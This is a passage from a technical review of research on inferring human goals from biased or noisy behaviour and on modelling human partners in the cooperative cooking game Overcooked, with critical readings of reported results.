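| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
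| Algorithm 2 (no known rewards) | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But when there was no noise, assuming that the person planned optimally worked just as well, even though five of those six people were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because most biased people still reach the best square eventually, and a machine that has located that square can go there and stay.

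The last row replaces the network with an exact calculation. For an optimal person, this recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1. The main text reports 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but the appendix reports that figure for a variant that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn, and 88.5% for the version that adjusts them together. With either figure, the learned planner lost about 10 percentage points or more. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

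The appendix doesn't fully support that conclusion. Without noise, the exact planner did better than both algorithms for all six people, including the biased ones. But with noise, its score fell to between 8% and 48% for four of the six, which pulled its overall average below that of either algorithm. Real people's choices are noisy, so the approximate network may be worth using despite its drawbacks.

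The appendix also gives a clear example of the impossibility result. Shah and colleagues ran Algorithm 2 without first training the network to imitate optimal agents. They then moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and tested how well each method predicted people's actions. The version without this training predicted best for all 12 people, with accuracies of 62% to 73%, yet it recovered only 2.6% of the reward. It had found a planner and a goal that together predicted behaviour in new grids, but the goal was useless.

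Shah and colleagues used no human data, which they name as a core limitation. Each simulated person also had the same bias in every grid, so the study could not test the assumption that people plan the same way across environments. They call this assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. The evidence on individual consistency supports their caution. A planner learned from how Ana walks through one building might help infer her goals in another building, but there is little reason to expect it to help infer her goals from her pension decisions.

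### How wrong the model of a person can be

No model of Ana's planning will be perfect, so it matters how much an error in the model distorts the inferred goal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a machine that was given the type of bias with one that always assumed softmax choice. The wrong assumption harmed the inference much more than the biases themselves did.

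In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A machine that assumes softmax choice infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

A known bias can even make goals easier to infer. An optimal person always prefers a gamble worth $11 or $100 to a sure $10, so their choices reveal only the order of the values. Someone who makes softmax choices with β = 0.5 takes the $11 gamble about 62% of the time and the $100 gamble almost always, so their choices also reveal how large the differences are.

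Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true policy, which is the average amount by which the model's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of a perfect model.

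Their first, discouraging result is that when actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, a model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong goal. The proof changes the person's policy only around the actions that the machine observes. If the machine sees one steering angle, for example, a person with a particular unusual goal is made a billion times as likely to choose angles within a tiny interval around it. When the interval is narrow enough, this hardly affects their overall behaviour, but it makes the unusual goal by far the best explanation of the observed angle. A machine whose model leaves out this quirk will infer a different goal.

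Nobody is likely to have a bias that matches the machine's data so precisely. Hong and colleagues therefore added a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely doesn't become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make them switch. With θ* as the true goal and θ̃ as the inferred one, they proved that

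$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence of the model}$$

The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Because the error in the goal is squared in the bound, cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the typical error that the bound allows. If c is very small, the bound may be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

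They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The goal to infer was the pad's position. Players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a method that assumed near-optimal play would infer the wrong position.

Hong and colleagues pooled the ten players' data and trained a network to imitate them. They then gradually mixed this network into a model of near-optimal play. The inferred position became more accurate as the mixture came closer to the imitation network.

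This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer, but a real model might become more accurate overall and still be wrong about something that matters for inferring the goal. The network also represents an average of ten people, so the test can't show how well the method would infer one player's goal.

The bound is consistent with the damage Chan and colleagues found, because treating a short-sighted person as a softmax chooser is a large error. A model fitted in another task could easily be that far off, because the fitted loss-aversion coefficient differed so much between lotteries and a card game.

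### Limits on planning and attention

A researcher can also build a particular limitation into the planner and estimate its size. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that people search for a good action and stop when they run out of time or effort. Their budget is the number of steps they search. If Ana usually prefers the orange exit of a maze but takes the blue one when the route to the orange exit is hard to find, a small budget explains both choices. Softmax choice depends only on the true values of the options, so it can't explain the switch if both routes are as long as before.

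The method estimates people's budgets and goals together. In mazes with simulated people, it predicted 44% of moves correctly, compared with 20% for softmax choice. But the simulated people searched exactly as the model assumes, so this mainly shows that the method can recover a budget when its assumptions are true.

The gains were tiny with real people. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener tries to pick it out. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, their model identified the colour the speaker meant 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the softmax version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than softmax, at 82.7% compared with 83.5%. In chess, it predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% to 43.8% for the alternative.

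In chess, the estimated budgets rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time available for each move. People also reason more deeply in matrix games when they face a better opponent. A budget estimated from Ana's blitz games would therefore be too small for a long game, even though the rules are the same. Jacob and colleagues fitted each task separately and estimated budgets for groups of players, so they didn't test whether one person's budget carries over from chess to other tasks.

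Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model what people fail to notice. Their driver plans optimally, but from a simplified picture of the road that leaves out objects that seem unimportant. The driver may also be biased towards noticing or ignoring a type of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice, while someone from southern California may not. If the Californian drives straight over an icy patch, someone using a method that assumes full attention could conclude that the driver doesn't mind skidding.

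Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 drives. They inferred a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car has such serious consequences that drivers notice parked cars almost regardless of their bias, so the bias has little effect on how they drive. The researchers then applied the method to road scenes from real traffic data, but the drivers whose biases they estimated were still simulated.

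The model has a separate bias for each type of object. A driver's habit of ignoring ice might carry over to other icy roads, but the model gives no reason to expect the same driver to ignore cyclists.

### From behaviour straight to goals

Shah and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy in their study on the network's approximate planning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by not learning a planner. Instead, it trains a neural network to predict the reward behind a behaviour, using many examples where the reward is known.

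They reran the grid test with the same 12 types of simulated people. For every type, their method came close to the maximum score and did at least as well as Algorithm 1. So the difficulty in the 2019 study came largely from learning a planner and then working backwards through it. With enough known rewards, a machine can correct for the simulated people's biases in these grids without knowing what those biases are.

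The method also worked when the demonstrator never tried to reach the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards that place, without touching the object. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal at once, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three standard methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or below.

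Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the inferred rewards approach the best possible estimate as the amount of data grows. One condition is that the behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution. This condition replaces the assumption that people plan the same way in similar environments, but it is no easier to satisfy when the task changes.

Another of their tests shows why that matters. Some of the simulated demonstrators always reached for the mirror image of their goal, on the opposite side of the table. The error was the same every time, so the network learned to reverse it. But if someone then reached directly for what they wanted, the network would presumably send the robot to the wrong side. Similarly, a correction learned from Ana's gambles could lead to the wrong conclusion about what she wants when she chooses a route, if her bias is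 different there.

All of these demonstrators were simulated, but Schwarzer and colleagues cite several earlier studies that used known rewards with real people to estimate how noisily they choose or what they wrongly believe about their surroundings. For example, one study estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they wanted to avoid obstacles. Such assumptions are reasonable in a driving task but harder to make about how Ana wants to spend her retirement.

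People also change as they practise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on learning people's biases assumes that their policy stays fixed. The paper instead tries to infer the goals of someone who is still learning. If Ana is new to a city, her first routes to the airport may reveal more about what she doesn't know than about what she wants.

To test transfer directly, researchers could pay real people to do two different tasks. The researchers would give the machine the payments for the first task but not the second, and see whether learning how someone plans in the first helps it infer what they are trying to earn in the second. Substituting another person's record from the first task, as Asano and colleagues did, would show whether any benefit came from knowing the individual.

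## Models of human partners in the cooking game Overcooked

A robot that cooks with Ana needs some way to predict what she will do next, even when her goal is known, because two cooks who both want to make dinner can still reach for the same pan. Researchers study this problem in Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. They want to build agents (artificial players) that can work with a partner they have never trained or played with, an ability called zero-shot coordination.

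### The game and one of its kitchens

Most of this research uses a simplified version of the game from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Two chefs share a kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game usually lasts 400 steps. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. According to the participant instructions in *CooT* (2025), people play with the arrow keys and the space bar, and the two chefs can't occupy the same square.

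In the layout called Coordination Ring, a counter in the middle of a small room leaves only a loop to walk around. The chefs have to travel between the bottom left and top right corners, and they can go in either direction as long as they both choose the same one. If Ana goes clockwise and her partner goes anticlockwise, they will meet face to face and one of them will have to back up. The chefs can watch each other, though, and adjust.

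Other layouts present different problems. In Counter Circuit, players can save time by passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone. A new layout keeps the rules but changes which routes players can take and how they can divide the work, so it is a bigger change than a new pair of gambles. *MEAL* (2025) notes that even a small change in layout can substantially change the situations agents face.

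### Training with an imitation of people

Engineers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing with copies of itself. This has produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to show why self-play is riskier in cooperative games. In the competitive example, an agent that expects a perfect opponent chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points and earns 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, an agent that expects a perfect partner chooses a move that could earn 8 points but earns only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

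To train an agent to play with human partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing five layouts and kept 12 to 17 games per layout. They used half of these games for behaviour cloning, which means training a neural network to imitate a player. The network predicted the player's next action from 64 numbers describing the situation, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. They then trained the agent by trial and error with this imitation model as its partner. A second imitation model, trained on the other half of the games, took the place of the human partner when they tested the agent.

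They compared this agent with one trained by self-play and one trained in a small population of agents that played with one another. The two agents trained without human data did very well with partners from their own training. When paired with the stand-in for a person, they struggled even to match the score that an imitation model got with the same partner.

Each of sixty online participants then played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored higher than both rivals in three layouts and about as high as the better rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. When they included these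 games, the advantage over self-play was just short of significant (p = 0.06).

The imitation model was poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which Carroll and colleagues think is why the agent did less well there. They also built a planner that calculates its best action assuming its partner will behave exactly as the model predicts. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but with a model trained on other games in the same kitchen, it often got stuck in a loop and scored few or no points.

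Carroll and colleagues trained separate imitation models and agents for each layout, so they didn't test transfer to a new kitchen. They did test the imitation models on new people, who were playing with a machine instead of another person. The models predicted these people's actions much better than the self-play agents did.

The imitation model might also have helped because it is more erratic than a self-play agent and so exposes its partner to more situations during training, whether or not it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, but they suggest training one agent on many layouts to test whether variety alone could enable self-play agents to work well with people.

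### Partners with different habits, skills and goals

Variety can also come from the partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents separately so that the agents could settle on different habits, such as which way to step when two chefs meet. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners of varying skill. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them.

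In a study with 114 people, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, within a population of agents, or with an imitation model. People also preferred playing with it. However, the imitation model was trained on about a third as much data per layout as the one in Carroll and colleagues' study, so the comparison was a weak test of the value of human data.

Although Fictitious Co-Play uses no human data, it assumes that people differ in roughly the way that partly trained agents do. When Strouse and colleagues left the less skilled partners out of training, the agent's average with a stand-in for a person fell from 10.6 soups per game to 4.7. Preparing the agent for mistakes evidently mattered more than preparing it for different habits among experts.

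All the partners in this method also learn to pursue the official score, which a person may not do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where onion soup earns points fastest. A Fictitious Co-Play agent learns to make only onion soup. If a person starts a tomato soup, the agent ruins it by adding onions.

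Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner a hidden reward for certain events, such as picking up a tomato or putting a dish on a counter. They choose the size of each reward at random and train a partner to maximize the total. They keep a varied selection of these partners, add others that try to maximize the official score, and train the final agent with all of them.

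Yu and colleagues call the hidden rewards biases, but someone who makes tomato soup because she dislikes onions is not making a mistake. They prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward that can produce it. This is less informative than it sounds, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that one can find a suitable goal for any behaviour. The substantive assumption is that people's quirks mostly concern a short list of events, which the researchers have to choose for each game.

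Yu and colleagues first tested the agent with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot. The agent scored 278 points, compared with 16 to 23 for three methods without hidden rewards. They then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five layouts. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, the agent and its human partners averaged 383 points, while the other methods averaged 317 to 324. The agent was also significantly better in Counter Circuit, but about equal to the others in two simpler onion-only kitchens. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot, averaging 1.4 times per game.

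Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, instead build known human biases and limitations into the training partners. In the abstract, they report that this improved performance in Overcooked compared with methods that leave such biases out, but they mention no test with real people. The approach assumes that biases psychologists have found elsewhere also affect how people play the game.

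This requires less than transferring a fitted model. Researchers don't have to know how strong a bias Ana will show in the kitchen, because they can train the agent with partners who show it to different degrees. Even if the loss-aversion coefficient from her gambles is wrong for the kitchen, one of those partners may play like her. But the range of partners has to be wide enough to include someone like Ana, and training with such a range may produce an agent that helps her less than one trained specifically for her.

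Real players don't fit neatly into a few types either. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent with partners that follow different conventions. In a study with 25 people on the Coordination Ring layout, teams with this agent outscored the average for people paired with an expert human (p = 0.045). But only 47% of the situations the agent encountered with people clearly matched a convention from its training.

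### Whether human data improves the agent

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines simulated partners with human data. Its method, GAMMA, uses one neural network to summarise a player's style in 16 numbers and another to predict the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. This design is similar to that of EIDT, which reduced a person's choices to a point on a plane. GAMMA can also generate new partners from new sets of numbers. Numbers between those of two recorded players, for example, may produce a style that neither of them used.

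To make the partners more human, Liang and colleagues summarise a small set of human games in the same way and average the results. They then draw new partners from near this average and train the model further on the human games. The method assumes that people's styles are among or close to those the model was first trained on, so that a few dozen human games are enough to locate them.

The researchers tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games of Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter. In the harder version, players can make onion or tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The table gives average team scores for seven of the agents. "Varied simulated partners" come from a method similar to Fictitious Co-Play that also rewards the partners for behaving differently from one another.

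| Partners in training | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play partners | No | 26 | 34 |
| Generated from Fictitious Co-Play partners | No | 58 | 65 |
| Varied simulated partners | No | 76 | 64 |
| Generated from varied simulated partners | No | 81 | 88 |
| Imitation model | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| Generated from human games | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| Generated from varied simulated partners, steered towards human games | Yes | 91 | 93 |

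The agent trained with the imitation model did much better than the Fictitious Co-Play agent in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. However, Liang and colleagues used only 24 Fictitious Co-Play partners, compared with the original 96. Training with the varied simulated partners produced a better agent than training with the imitation model in Counter Circuit, but a worse one in the harder kitchen. Whether training with human data works better therefore depends on the kitchen and on which simulated partners it is compared with.

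The best evidence on what human data adds comes from comparing the two agents whose partners GAMMA generated from the varied simulated ones. Steering these partners towards human games raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in the harder kitchen. If the averages are independent, these gains are about 2.8 and 1.2 standard errors, so only the gain in Counter Circuit is clear.

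The paper's text claims the steered agent beat the best earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in its table imply gains of about 20% and 9%. The 9% gain, over the imitation-trained agent, was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). GAMMA depends on the variety of the partners it learns from. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter, and an agent trained with partners generated from them scored only 35 there.

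A method's implementation can affect its score as much as the choice of method. When Yu and colleagues reran Fictitious Co-Play in the layout called Asymmetric Advantages with Carroll and colleagues' imitation models as partners, it scored 283 points in one of the two starting positions. The best previously published score for that test was 141. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) also warns that versions of Overcooked vary greatly in difficulty. A comparison between methods is therefore most informative when one team runs both in the same version, though even then one of them may be poorly tuned.

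### What a team score leaves out

A high team score doesn't show that an agent has a good model of people, because the person may be adapting to the agent. In one layout in Carroll and colleagues' study, the self-play agents kept taking soups out by a particular route even when a person was in the way, and people learned to move aside. The imitation model that stood in for people in simulation couldn't learn to do this, which may be why self-play agents did relatively better with real people than in simulation.

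In the GAMMA study, people's scores also improved with practice, and about half the participants said they were new to Overcooked. A model based on Ana's first few games may soon be out of date. Hidden-Utility Self-Play has a similar limitation, since the proof that it can represent any way of playing covers only people who don't adapt to their partner.

A person can also make up for a bad partner by doing most of the work, so both Yu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the agents. Their opinions didn't always match the scores. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with partners generated from human games had a lower average score than the one trained with the imitation model, but people rated it higher.

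Overcooked may also be too easy a test of coordination. *OvercookedV2* (2025) concludes that the original game doesn't pose a meaningful zero-shot coordination challenge, which casts doubt on methods tested only there. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so an agent can often react to what its partner has just done instead of predicting it. An agent that succeeds in this game without a human model might therefore still need one when it has to commit to a plan before seeing what its partner does.

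### Kitchens the model has not seen

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, tested whether a model of human play could work in new kitchens. They assumed that people play more like an expert than like someone pressing keys at random. They first trained a self-play agent on kitchens drawn from about ten trillion possible layouts. They then used its network as the starting point for an imitation model, which only had to learn from the human data how people differ from experts. The data came from one game in each of 40 kitchens, and they tested the model in five others.

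An ordinary imitation model, which starts from random settings, never delivered a soup in the new kitchens. The model that started from expert play did, and its scores were much closer to those of the people it imitated. But the two models predicted individual actions about equally badly, with negative log-likelihoods of 1.60 for the ordinary model and 1.70 for the other. Guessing evenly among the six actions would give 1.79.

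The ordinary model's score came mainly from predicting that the player would wait, which players do in about 55% of steps. Judging by negative log-likelihood alone would therefore have favoured the model that couldn't cook. Models trained on data from the test kitchens scored about 1.1, although Yang and colleagues suspect they had partly memorised the games. By this measure, much of what the models learned about players in one kitchen didn't carry over to another.

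The best agents trained with the new human models usually scored higher in the unfamiliar kitchens than the self-play agent, but sometimes only slightly. The self-play agent did better than an agent trained with the ordinary imitation model. Training an agent with a bad model of people can thus be worse than assuming that people play like experts.

However, this study used only simulated people. The main simulated player planned sensibly but waited at random half the time, so it fitted the assumption that people are slowed-down experts. When Yang and colleagues used it to predict real players' actions, it scored 1.62, not much better than guessing. Real people may also have habits that depend on the kitchen, such as never thinking to pass an onion across a counter. The study can't show whether a model would carry such habits over correctly.

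*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) pursues an idea suggested by Carroll and colleagues, training agents by self-play in many different kitchens without human data. It reports that the agents could work with new partners in kitchens they had never seen, and cooperated successfully with human users. An agent trained in thousands of kitchens can't rely on one memorised routine, so it may learn more general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way. If these habits work with people, Ana's robot may not need a detailed model of her to be a reasonable partner.

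A human model could still improve the agent further. Yang and colleagues' self-play agent had also trained in many kitchens, and the agents with a human model still did a little better with simulated people. To test this properly, researchers would need to train two agents in the same range of kitchens, give only one a model fitted to real players, and pair both with new people in a kitchen missing from all the data.

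None of the human studies described here made that comparison. Other research changes the kitchen or the recipe but uses artificial partners or mistakes specified in advance. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains on four standard layouts and tests on Coordination Ring, but it models artificial agents. *BCR-DRL* (2024) reuses Carroll and colleagues' imitation models in three of the original layouts but tests generalization with a synthetic partner.

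*On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-set Embodied Assistance* (2026) comes closer to a new task by testing assistance with three recipes that weren't in the training data. It lists two possible mistakes for each, such as putting three tomatoes in the pot instead of two tomatoes and an onion. These lists can be used to test whether an assistant recognises an unfamiliar mistake, but not whether a player's mistakes with one recipe help predict their mistakes with another.
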